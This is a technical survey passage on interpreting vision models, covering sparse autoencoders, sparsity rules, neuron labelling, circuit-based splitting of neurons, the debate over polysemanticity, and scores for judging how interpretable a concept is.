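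In feature absorption, a general unit fails to fire on some examples of its concept because more specific units fire instead. A "dog" unit might fire on every breed except dalmatians, because the "dalmatian" unit's atom already contains the dog direction and firing both units would increase the sparsity penalty. This is easy to miss because the "dog" unit's top images all show dogs, and the absence of dalmatians doesn't stand out.

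A further problem is dead units, which never fire and so have no top images to interpret. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained SAEs with 8,192 units on ImageNet. In one setting they counted 177 dead units for SigLIP2, 22 for CLIP and none for a transformer trained on class labels. A common remedy is to make the dead units that come closest to firing reconstruct what the rest of the SAE missed, which gives them a training signal again.

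A larger dictionary doesn't solve these problems. Klotz and colleagues found that adding units made it easier to find ones that matched attributes labelled by people. But when they changed a single attribute in an image, the matched units tended to respond less reliably. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

### Choosing a sparsity rule

Most types of SAE differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse.

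| Rule | How it works | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Adds the size of the code to the loss | Simple to train | Shrinkage, dead units, and no direct control over the number of active units |
| TopK | Keeps the *k* largest values for each token | No penalty-induced shrinkage; a known number of active units | A blank wall gets as many units as a crowded street |
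| BatchTopK | Keeps the *n* × *k* largest values across *n* tokens | Complex patches can use more units | A token's code depends on the rest of the batch, unless a fixed threshold replaces the rule after training |
| JumpReLU | Gives each unit a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged | Large values keep their size; the number of active units can vary | The jump at the threshold has no useful gradient, so training needs an approximation |
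| Matryoshka | Nests small dictionaries inside larger ones | Keeps general features alongside specific ones | Several reconstructions to train, and several sizes to choose |
| Matching pursuit | Picks atoms one at a time and subtracts each from the token | Allows atoms to overlap | Slower, and cannot undo a poor early choice |

For the patch (0.8, 0.3), a JumpReLU threshold of 0.25 leaves both values unchanged, but a grass value of 0.2 would become zero. TopK and JumpReLU reconstruct about equally well. In Fel and colleagues' comparison on DINOv2, TopK explained 89.5 per cent of the variance and JumpReLU explained 89.9 per cent, compared with 83.9 per cent for the L1 penalty.

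A less obvious weakness of TopK is that units just below the cut-off receive no training signal from the reconstruction, so they can respond moderately to all sorts of images. Jacquier and colleagues penalised the values that TopK discards. This hardly changed reconstruction, and it made the images that activated each unit more alike in all three image models they tested. An L1 penalty can therefore be useful alongside TopK if it applies only to the discarded values.

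The Matryoshka design is meant to reduce absorption. Its smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every token using only its own units, which are too few to cover individual breeds, so it needs a "dog" unit that also fires on dalmatians. The larger dictionaries contain the smaller ones and can add a unit for the spots.

Matching pursuit helps when atoms overlap. Suppose the atom for "dog" is (1, 0), the atom for "spaniel" is (0.8, 0.6), and a dog of another breed has the activation (1, 0). An encoder whose rows equal the atoms gives 1 for "dog" but also 0.8 for "spaniel". Matching pursuit selects "dog" first and subtracts it, which leaves a residual of zero, so "spaniel" stays at zero.

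*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that this design recovers hierarchical features that standard SAEs miss. It also warns that the method may work poorly on flat categories or fail under extreme noise. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the claim about hierarchy only with small experiments on handwritten digits.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared an L1 penalty, TopK and matching pursuit on patch tokens from three image models and three datasets. About 50 per cent of the units were active with the L1 penalty, 20 per cent with TopK and 0.8 per cent with matching pursuit. All three explained roughly 90 per cent or more of the variance. Matching pursuit clearly gave the sparsest codes, but the comparison favours it, because an SAE with half its units active is hardly sparse and a different *λ* might have made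 it sparser. The matching pursuit dictionaries also contained nearly parallel atoms, with overlaps of 0.84 to 0.99, so sparse codes don't guarantee the nearly perpendicular directions that the linear representation hypothesis assumes.

### Patch tokens or whole-image vectors

An SAE can train on one vector per image, usually the CLS token, or on the patch tokens. With one vector per image, a unit can indicate that a picture contains a dog but not where the dog is. Patch tokens give the unit a value at every location, and these values form a map.

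In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) built an SAE of this kind, PatchSAE, for CLIP. They trained its 49,152 units on both the patch tokens and the CLS token. With the same *λ*, an SAE trained only on CLS tokens had about 25 active units per token, and PatchSAE had about 149. The tokens have different distributions, and the same penalty can affect each differently, so this difference doesn't mean that a patch contains six times as many concepts as a picture.

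The maps also need some caution because a few patch tokens in large vision transformers, often in plain background areas, have unusually large activations and store information about the whole image. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) compared two crops of each image, the second shifted by one patch, so that most patches had identical pixels in both. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the CLS token's attention to ordinary patches moved by about 2.5 patch widths between the crops, while its attention to the high-activation patches moved by 5.4.

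In the same test on SAE features, most features stayed roughly in place, but some groups jumped to other locations. For those groups, the brightest patch on the map may just be a piece of sky where the information happens to be stored.

A whole-image SAE may find "street" and a patch SAE may find "car" and "crosswalk", but neither shows how these concepts are related. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) learn these relations in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*. They train the two SAEs separately, then learn a table of links that predicts each whole-image unit from a few patch units, using only positive weights. Finally, they alternate between adjusting the patch SAE and adjusting the links.

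They tested the links on photographs in which annotators had marked the parts of objects from 11 broad categories, such as a bird's head, wings and tail. They used the labels to select the unit that best matched each category and each part, then checked whether the table linked the right units. The table's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false links, was 0.893, compared with 0.714 for linking units that often fire together. With TopK instead of BatchTopK, the gap was smaller, 0.751 against 0.697. The learned links are better than co-occurrence at recovering which parts belong to which category, but this doesn't establish that CLIP uses the parts to recognise the object.

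### Keeping atoms close to real activations

An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere, and Fel and colleagues saw two problems with this. First, two training runs on the same data can produce clearly different dictionaries, which makes it hard to treat either one as the model's concepts. Second, an atom may point in a direction where no real activation lies, so moving a token along it has no meaningful effect on the model.

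Their archetypal SAE requires every atom to lie in the convex hull of the activations, the set of all their weighted averages. For the five fur and grass patches of the last section, the hull is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so an atom at (−1, 0) is impossible. Convex NMF has the same constraint, *D* = *WA*, but *W* has one weight for every pair of atom and data point, which comes to 500 billion weights for 2,000 atoms and 250 million tokens.

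Fel and colleagues therefore used k-means to reduce the tokens to 32,000 centroids. These are raw material for the atoms, not concepts in themselves. With the centroids as the rows of *C*, the dictionary is

*D* = *WC* + *Λ*, with *W* ≥ 0 and each row of *W* adding up to one

A centroid is an average, so the most extreme activations lie outside the hull of the centroids. The correction *Λ* lets each atom move a short distance outside the hull, up to a fixed limit. The version without *Λ* is called A-SAE, and the relaxed version is called RA-SAE. Both can use TopK or any other sparsity rule for the codes.

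The relaxed version explained 89.3 per cent of the variance on DINOv2, almost the same as an ordinary TopK SAE. Its atoms were much closer to real activations, scoring 0.060 compared with the TopK SAE's 0.551 on a measure where zero is best. The 16,000 concepts in another dictionary included one for the shadows of dogs and one that fired on barbers but not on their clients.

They also made collages of four objects and checked whether some unit could detect each object. On DINOv2, RA-SAE was correct 94 per cent of the time and the TopK SAE 81 per cent. The image sets contained 9 to 20 different objects, so if all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would be correct in 56 to 80 per cent of cases. The TopK SAE's score is therefore weak, and RA-SAE's improvement over it is more substantial than a 13-point difference would normally be.

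The constraint also has drawbacks. As with convex NMF, an atom can't be much purer than the purest patches. The design prioritises staying close to the data over keeping directions separate. The archetypal dictionary contained atoms that were almost parallel, with a largest overlap of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK.

### What SAEs found in image models

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2, each with 24,576 units and 100 million patch activations from the model's second-to-last layer. In CLIP they found a unit for Brazil that fired on views of Rio de Janeiro, the flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another fired on crashes in both photographs and cartoons. The DINOv2 unit closest to "Brazil" responded most strongly to lamps. Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions, which group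 pictures that look nothing alike.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence consists of selected examples, and the training settings were chosen by looking at the resulting features. A concept missing from one DINOv2 dictionary may appear in another, or several units may share it.

Suppressing some units has the expected effect on a model's output. Suppressing a "blue feathers" unit in a picture of a blue jay changed the answer of a CLIP-based bird classifier to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" unit in DINOv2 changed the labels for a beach to "earth" and "water" and left the rest of the scene nearly the same. Without a success rate over many units, it is unclear how typical these cases are.

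Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to study CLIP more broadly. Units that fired often and strongly tended to be easier to interpret than those that fired rarely and weakly, many of which were impossible to interpret. Some units responded to both pictures and writing, and one detected the printed word "milk". The concepts also varied by layer. For a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top units in layer 11 represented the bridge, while those in layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape.

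Lim and colleagues then used PatchSAE to study what changes when CLIP adapts to a new task. The adaptation method, MaPLe, adds a few learned tokens and leaves the original weights unchanged. On a set of flower photographs, it raised accuracy from 56 to 88 per cent, yet almost all the most active units for each class stayed the same. On satellite images, accuracy rose from 43 to 73 per cent, and about four new units per class became highly active. They conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to new labels. But the main comparison used an SAE trained on the original CLIP, and that SAE may have no atoms for directions that only the adapted model uses.

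*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a toolkit with more than 80 trained SAEs and transcoders for vision models. Its SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 had around 500 or more active units per patch, while SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small had 12 to 74 per token. This is possibly because this CLIP model divides an image into only about 50 patches, so each patch contains more to describe. PatchSAE's 149 active units fit this explanation, since its patches cover a quarter of the area, but its training settings differed. Joseph and colleagues also suggest that images may be denser than text, or that training methods designed for language may suit vision poorly. When they forced the number of active units down to 64 or 128, the features still mixed several meanings.

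Joseph and colleagues also found that replacing CLIP's activations with an SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowered the model's loss, although the reconstruction contains less information. The effect was clearest for TopK SAEs trained on CLS tokens and grew in the later layers. They suspect that the SAE removes noise. However, a lower loss alone does not show that the model has improved. With Lim and colleagues' PatchSAE, CLIP's loss fell from 1.96 to 1.89, but its accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 68.3 to 64.8 per cent.

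All of these SAEs describe one layer at a time, so they don't reveal which earlier layers produced a feature. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from language models to address this. A cross-layer transcoder computes sparse codes at every layer and reconstructs each feed-forward output from the codes of that layer and all earlier ones. Since the reconstruction is a sum, researchers can measure how much each layer contributes to it.

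In CLIP, a patch token's output at each layer came mostly from that layer's codes, while the CLS token's output drew on codes from many layers. The model kept most of its accuracy when its final representation included only the four most important of the twelve layers' contributions. However, the method replaces only the feed-forward steps, so it doesn't explain how attention moves information between patches.

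## Sorting neurons into groups with a shared meaning

A sparse autoencoder replaces the network's neurons with learned units. Other methods keep the neurons but can group those that share a meaning, and can split a neuron that has several meanings by sorting the inputs that activate it.

### Joining neurons that respond alike

Joining requires a measure of how similar two neurons are. One option is to compare their activations over a set of images. Take a neuron that responds to grass and another that responds to the colour green:

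| Image | Grass neuron | Green neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dog on a lawn | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0 | 0 |
| Green car | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.64. Without the green car, it rises above 0.99, and a clustering algorithm would almost certainly put the two neurons in the same group. The groups therefore depend on whether the images include any that distinguish the meanings.

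Comparing weights avoids this problem because it needs no images. Each hidden neuron in ViT-Base has 768 input weights, which determine what activates it, and 768 output weights, which determine what it adds to the token. If two neurons in a layer have the same input weights and offsets, they fire together on every image. But neurons with different input weights can also fire together, for example if one responds to fur and the other to the shape of an ear.

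Neurons can instead be grouped by their effect, using their output weights. Comparing these weights across layers only makes sense if a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next. Shone and Dunlap tested this in language models by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers.

In CLIP, a direction in the weights can be named without running any images. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) multiplied each attention head's value map by its output map and decomposed the result into singular vectors. Because CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, they could describe each vector as a weighted sum of a few phrases. For one vector in a late layer, the phrases included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". They studied attention heads and did not group them, but the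 same projection could be applied to neurons' output weights.

The third option is to label every neuron and group those that get the same label. The groups then come with names, but they are only as precise as the vocabulary used for labeling.

### Labelled neurons, layer by layer

Dorszewski and colleagues labelled neurons in every layer of four vision transformers: DINOv2, CLIP, a model trained on ImageNet labels, and MAE, which learned to fill in masked parts of images. They used the tool CLIP-Dissect with 113,305 images and a list of 20,000 common English words.

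The tool first uses CLIP to measure how well each word fits each image. It then records which images activate a neuron most and gives every word a score:

score(word) = log *p*(word | top images) − *λ* log *p*(word)

The second term penalises words that fit almost any picture. Suppose "outdoors" has a probability of 0.10 for the neuron's top images and also 0.10 overall, while "grass" has 0.05 for the top images but only 0.01 overall. With *λ* = 1, "outdoors" scores 0 and "grass" scores log 5, or about 1.6, so the neuron gets the label "grass".

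Dorszewski and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768 in each layer. In all four models, colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and in MAE they accounted for almost half the labelled neurons in the middle layers. Objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers.

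The number of different labels roughly doubled in deeper layers, from fewer than 100 in the early layers. In the first layer of the model trained on ImageNet labels, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas most labels in the late layers occurred only once or twice.

ResNet50, a convolutional network, showed the same progression from colours to textures to objects. Its early layers can only process small areas of the image, so it has to build up complex shapes gradually. A transformer can combine information from the whole image in its first layer, but these transformers also started with simple properties.

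The increase in the number of different labels is harder to interpret. The 19 "green" neurons may respond to different shades or to green in different places. Of the 1,450 words used as labels, only 45 were colours, while 449 were objects or machines, so some of the increase may simply reflect English having more words for objects than for colours. The cut-off is also designed to keep a similar number of neurons in every layer, so the results can't show whether late layers are easier to interpret than early ones.

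Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the transformers further to recognise eight types of blood cell, after which the late layers had fewer distinct labels. Labels for colours and textures became more common, and those for objects and activities less common. They describe the irrelevant concepts as forgotten. Gentile and colleagues, however, found that further training of CLIP mostly changed the strength of existing directions in its attention heads. The two studies looked at different parts of the network, so both may be right. A neuron can also lose its label while the information remains elsewhere in the layer.

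A more basic problem is that CLIP-Dissect relies on the images that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed CLIP-Dissect, later found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind weaker activations are often very different. They therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts instead of giving it a single label.

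### Splitting one neuron into several meanings

In 2023, Laura O'Mahony and colleagues described a simple way to split a neuron into separate concepts. They collected the images that activated the neuron most strongly, clustered them by the activations of the whole layer, and used each cluster's average activations as a concept vector. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues applied this procedure to singular directions.

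The weakness of this approach is that a layer's activations represent everything in the image. The method might split a dog neuron into "dogs on lawns" and "dogs on sofas", even though the neuron responds only to the dog in both cases.

For each of a neuron's top images, *PURE* (Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) computes how much each unit in a lower layer contributed to the neuron's activation. It then clusters the images by these contributions. Each cluster corresponds to a different circuit, meaning the set of lower units and connections that made the neuron fire. The method treats each circuit as a separate "virtual" neuron.

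Consider two neurons that both fire at 1.0 for a cat's face and for the front of a car. The table shows how much three lower-layer units contribute:

| Neuron and image | Whiskers | Headlights | V shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, cat | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Neuron A, car | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Neuron B, cat | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Neuron B, car | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The top images for neurons A and B look equally unrelated. But neuron A fires for different reasons on cats and cars, so splitting it makes sense. Neuron B responds to a V shape in both, and its contributions are nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.99), so splitting it would hide what it detects.

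The method can also separate images that belong together. A neuron for cars might rely on headlights in a front view and on wheels in a side view, so the method would find two circuits for one meaning. If the lower-layer units are polysemantic, a circuit made of them may be no easier to interpret than the original neuron.

*PURE* separated meanings better than activation-based methods in ResNets trained on ImageNet, as judged with CLIP. *Subnetworks and Superposition* also clusters the top images of filters, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, and then searches for a sparse subnetwork behind each meaning. O'Mahony and colleagues used a convolutional network too.

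None of these results shows that the methods work on vision transformers, where circuits are harder to trace because a hidden neuron receives contributions from every earlier layer through the residual stream. Attention may have brought some of these contributions from other patches.

Tigges and colleagues applied a similar idea to a transformer language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier units drive each neuron and how later units use its output, then clustered these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that was far more important than the rest, but they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

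### The dispute over replacing neurons

If most neurons were like neuron B, we would have much less reason to split them or to train sparse autoencoders. This is essentially Cammarata's position. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the debate, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1 responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

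Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's meaning grows in small, related steps during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these meanings were unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata says these figures depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

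Tigges and colleagues offer stronger evidence because they tested whether descriptions of neurons predict how the neurons behave. Given only a description, another model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the task was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.

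They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 per cent. This seems to contradict what Oikarinen and Weng found in vision models. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a high activation. The top 3 per cent of 50,000 images is 1,500 images, far more than people look at when naming a neuron.

Even if single neurons are easy to interpret, a model may use too many of them at once for anyone to follow. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 language models using the same limit on the increase in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest,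 but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

Shone and Dunlap take a middle position on this question, arguing that the information is distributed across neurons but that a person can still read it. In the language models they studied, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In their second article, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so learned directions still have a practical advantage.

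*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Disproving superposition would not settle that question. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for example when features are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "cat" as (0.71, 0.71) and "car" as (0.71, −0.71). The two features fit in two dimensions without interfering, yet the first neuron fires equally for both.

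*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence for distributed representations in AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Principal components explained its activations more completely and more understandably than single neurons did. However, Cammarata attributes the tangled late layers of Inception v1 to architectural problems that later designs fixed. AlexNet is older than Inception v1, so its neurons may be a poor guide to those of newer networks.

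### What vision transformers would have to show

The strongest evidence from vision for Cammarata's view is the retrained Inception v1, which is also convolutional. Vision transformers already have residual connections and normalisation, which help deep networks learn. If these changes made Inception v1's neurons easy to interpret, neurons in vision transformers may be easy to interpret too, but this needs to be tested.

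The check would have to use the 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 hidden units of ViT-Base, not the feed-forward outputs that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled. The counting would also differ from that in the language-model studies. It makes sense to count each sign separately in the Qwen models because their neurons can have large negative activations. In ViT-Base, the GELU function never goes below about −0.17, which leaves little room for a second meaning on the negative side.

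Descriptions written from one set of images would have to predict activations on new images, including moderate activations and the patches where they occur. The same procedure should also be applied to random directions and SAE features from the same layer. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that the describer can find something to say about any set of images.

The descriptions also need to cover what each neuron adds to the token. CLIP makes this easier because researchers can compare output directions with words, but DINOv2 has no text to compare them with. Researchers could instead switch a neuron off and see which later neurons or predictions change.

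Finally, researchers would need to trace the circuits of neurons whose top images look unrelated. If most of these neurons fire for the same reason each time, like neuron B, the case for replacing them is much weaker. Researchers would also need to count how many neurons a patch needs before the model's accuracy drops, and check whether that number grows with model size as it did in Gemma 3.

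## Naming a concept and measuring how interpretable it is

Clustering algorithms and sparse autoencoders number the concepts they find, as in "cluster 17" or "unit 4762", but don't name them. To name a concept, researchers usually start by looking at the ten or twenty images in which it is strongest. If the method works on patches, they can also draw a heat map of the concept's strength across each image. For example, if all the top images show dogs on lawns, the heat map shows whether the concept covers the dog or the grass.

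### Letting a model choose the name

Large dictionaries need an automatic labeling method. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to match words to a neuron's images. Dorszewski and colleagues later used it to label neurons in vision transformers.

The results depend heavily on how the tool measures the match. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output neurons of ResNet-50, where the right answer is the name of the class. With plain cosine similarity, the tool found the right name for 16 per cent of them, probably because this measure gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron. With their own score, it found the right name for 95 per cent. This score uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and multiplies the word's probabilities for them. Images lower in the ranking count for less, and no single unsuitable image can rule a word out. An image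 that doesn't fit the word at all divides the word's probability by 500 if it ranks first, and by about 33 if it ranks hundredth.

Output neurons are the easy case because training assigns each one a class. For hidden neurons, Oikarinen and Weng asked online workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well each neuron's label fitted the ten images that activated it most. The labels averaged 3.57 and randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, so the labels were clearly better than chance, but by only about one point.

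In early layers, the tool tends to name an object instead of the simple property that the neuron detects. It chose "zebra" for a neuron that probably responds to stripes and "underwater" for one that probably responds to blue (human annotators made the second mistake too). It can also name things that the images don't contain. Using CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 neurons that detect dog breeds. A precise name is therefore no evidence that the concept appears in the images.

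A word list can't express something like "the edge of a wing against the sky". Another approach uses a captioning model to describe the top images or patches, then a language model to identify what the captions have in common. This produces a full sentence, but it can only include details that appear in the captions.

### What the strongest images leave out

All these names depend on the images at the top of the list. Oikarinen and Weng checked labels against images sampled from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent of a neuron's activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1 per cent well, but images from the top 1 and 5 per cent were often only loosely related to the label, except for simple concepts such as colours.

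Some of this drift is unavoidable because the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images of each class, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Even with a perfect spaniel detector, nine-tenths of the top 1 per cent of images must show something else. The important measure is how strongly the detector responds to those other images.

Suppose a unit has an activation of about 0.95 on each of 20 photographs of dogs' faces and 0.3 on each of 2,000 photographs of brown carpet. Its top 20 images show only dogs, so anyone would name it "dog's face". But the carpets contribute 600 of its total activation of 619, or 97 per cent. If the rest of the network adds up these weaker activations, the unit mostly affects how the model processes carpets. Sampling a few images from each level of activation would reveal the unit's response to carpets.

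### Which activations to trust

Weak activations may not mean that the concept is present. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. In a Llama model that processes images and text, the heat map for "person" lit up over the dog, although the photograph contains no person. On the map for "car", many patches of the car were no brighter than the background.

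To find out which activations are reliable, they used photographs in which people had marked the area of each concept. They represented each concept as a vector, took its dot product with every token, and compared the scores of tokens inside the marked areas with those of tokens from images without the concept. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily. In one collection, even at the best depth, only about 40 per cent of the tokens inside a concept scored above the 98th percentile of the tokens outside it. But most images of a concept had at least one token above that threshold.

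The token in an image that responds most strongly to a concept is a good sign of whether the image contains it. For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the concept's tokens passed the threshold. Lower thresholds include more of the concept's tokens, but also more tokens from images without the concept.

This is consistent with the carpet example. Goldberg and colleagues started from concepts that people had already labelled and asked which activations show that those concepts are present. Someone naming an unknown unit doesn't know the concept yet, and the weaker activations may come from a second concept. The top 5 to 10 per cent is also much more than people look at when they choose a name, since it amounts to 500 to 1,000 tokens for a concept that covers 10,000.

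Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention heads that attend to tokens containing a concept and then add more of the concept to the tokens that are attending. In an idealised head of this kind, the gap between two tokens' scores grows in each layer by the factor

1 + *λγV*

Here *γ* measures how strongly the concept steers the head's attention, *λ* measures how strongly the head writes the concept back, and *V* is the attention-weighted variance of the tokens' scores. When a few tokens score far above the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest. The researchers also switched off heads in real models, starting with those most aligned with a concept. In 80 of 83 concept-model pairs, this shrank the gap between the top tokens and typical ones more than switching off heads in random order did.

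The study also compared k-means clusters with SAE units in CLIP. For each concept, the researchers used the labels to pick the cluster and the unit that detected it best. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of the concept's images that the method detects).

| Photographs | k-means, average token | k-means, strongest token | SAE, average token | SAE, strongest token |
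|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Pascal | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Using only the strongest token helps k-means a lot but makes no difference to the SAE, whose detection also hardly changes with the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty removes weak activations and shrinks strong ones, which leaves less contrast between them.

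The higher scores for k-means don't show that it finds better concepts. The researchers could use the best of six layers for each k-means concept, but they had only one ready-made SAE, from a single late layer.

### Scoring how alike a unit's images are

Most dictionaries have no labels to test against. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that needs none. Their Monosemanticity Score measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to each other:

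MS = sum of *ã*ₙ*ã*ₘ*s*ₙₘ ÷ sum of *ã*ₙ*ã*ₘ, over all pairs of different images *n* and *m*

The similarity *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity of the vectors that a separate model, usually DINOv2, produces for images *n* and *m*. The weight *ã*ₙ is the unit's activation on image *n*, rescaled so that the lowest activation is 0 and the highest is 1. A pair counts fully only if both images activate the unit strongly.

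In a hypothetical set of four images, two koalas have activations of 1 and 0.8, a truck has 0.1 and a sofa has 0. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the truck.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala and koala | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| First koala and truck | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Second koala and truck | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Three pairs with the sofa | 0 | any | 0 |

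The score is 0.738 / 0.98 = 0.75.

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which would give 0.738 / 6 = 0.12. Adding four images that don't activate the unit would raise the number of pairs to 28 and lower the score to 0.03, although the unit hasn't changed. Pach and colleagues report scores of 0.9 to 1.0, which are practically impossible under the printed formula, so they almost certainly divided by the total weight.

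To see whether the score agrees with people, they showed participants the top 16 images of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two scores were within 0.1 of each other, barely better than guessing, and 94 per cent when they were at least 0.8 apart. The score is good for separating clear units from confused ones, but it can't reliably rank units with similar scores. The participants saw only the top images, so the study can't reveal a problem like the brown carpets.

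In CLIP, the best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best SAE unit scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many units as the layer has dimensions, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. These are maximum scores, and the best of tens of thousands of units will usually score higher than the best of a thousand. A unit that fires on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1. Across all units, scores rose as the SAE widened to four times the layer's width and then fell, and the widest SAEs scored lower overall than those with no expansion.

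Sparser codes also raised the scores but worsened reconstruction. The SAE explained 31 per cent of the variance with one active unit per image and 75 per cent with 50. Pach and colleagues chose 20, which explained 67 per cent.

A low score doesn't always mean that a unit has several meanings. The pictures that activate the CLIP unit for Brazil, which Stevens and colleagues found, have one meaning but look nothing alike, and DINOv2 would probably rate them as dissimilar. (Comparisons between video models suffer from a further bias, which the section on motion covers.)

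### Scoring how well a description predicts activations

The Autointerpretability Score tests a written description by how well it predicts a unit's activations on new images. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in September 2026. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have LLaVA, a model that can describe images, write a caption for each cell.
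3. Find the ten images that activate a unit most. Give the language model Gemma the captions and activations for five of them, with the activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask it to describe the concept in one sentence.
4. Give Gemma this sentence with the captions for the other five top images and five random images, and ask it to predict the activation of each of the 160 cells.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

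A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true activations, and a score near 0 means the description is useless for predicting them.

Gemma described unit 4762 of one SAE as responding to green vegetation, especially the textures of leaves and grass, and the description scored 0.76. It doesn't mention sky, although one of the cells Gemma used to write it showed blue sky with clouds and had an activation of 6, compared with 5 for a cell of grass. Gemma also predicted 8 or 9 for several cells whose true value was 5, and correlation doesn't penalise this kind of exaggeration. A description with a high score is therefore useful but may be incomplete.

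Chiaburu and colleagues checked whether the captions matter by shuffling them between cells. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so Gemma's predictions weren't based only on the usual range of activations.

They also compared the automatic score with people's scores. Sixteen participants gave usable answers about two units, one for branches and one for water. Participants described each concept from five images and then predicted activations on ten others as low, medium or high. Gemma scored higher than the average participant on both units, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

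Six of the 20 test images had no activation in any cell, so no correlation could be computed for them. On the remaining 14, Gemma's scores correlated with people's at *r* = 0.62, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This result is encouraging, but the true agreement could be weak or very strong. Both units also had obvious meanings, so the study provides little evidence about units that are hard to describe.

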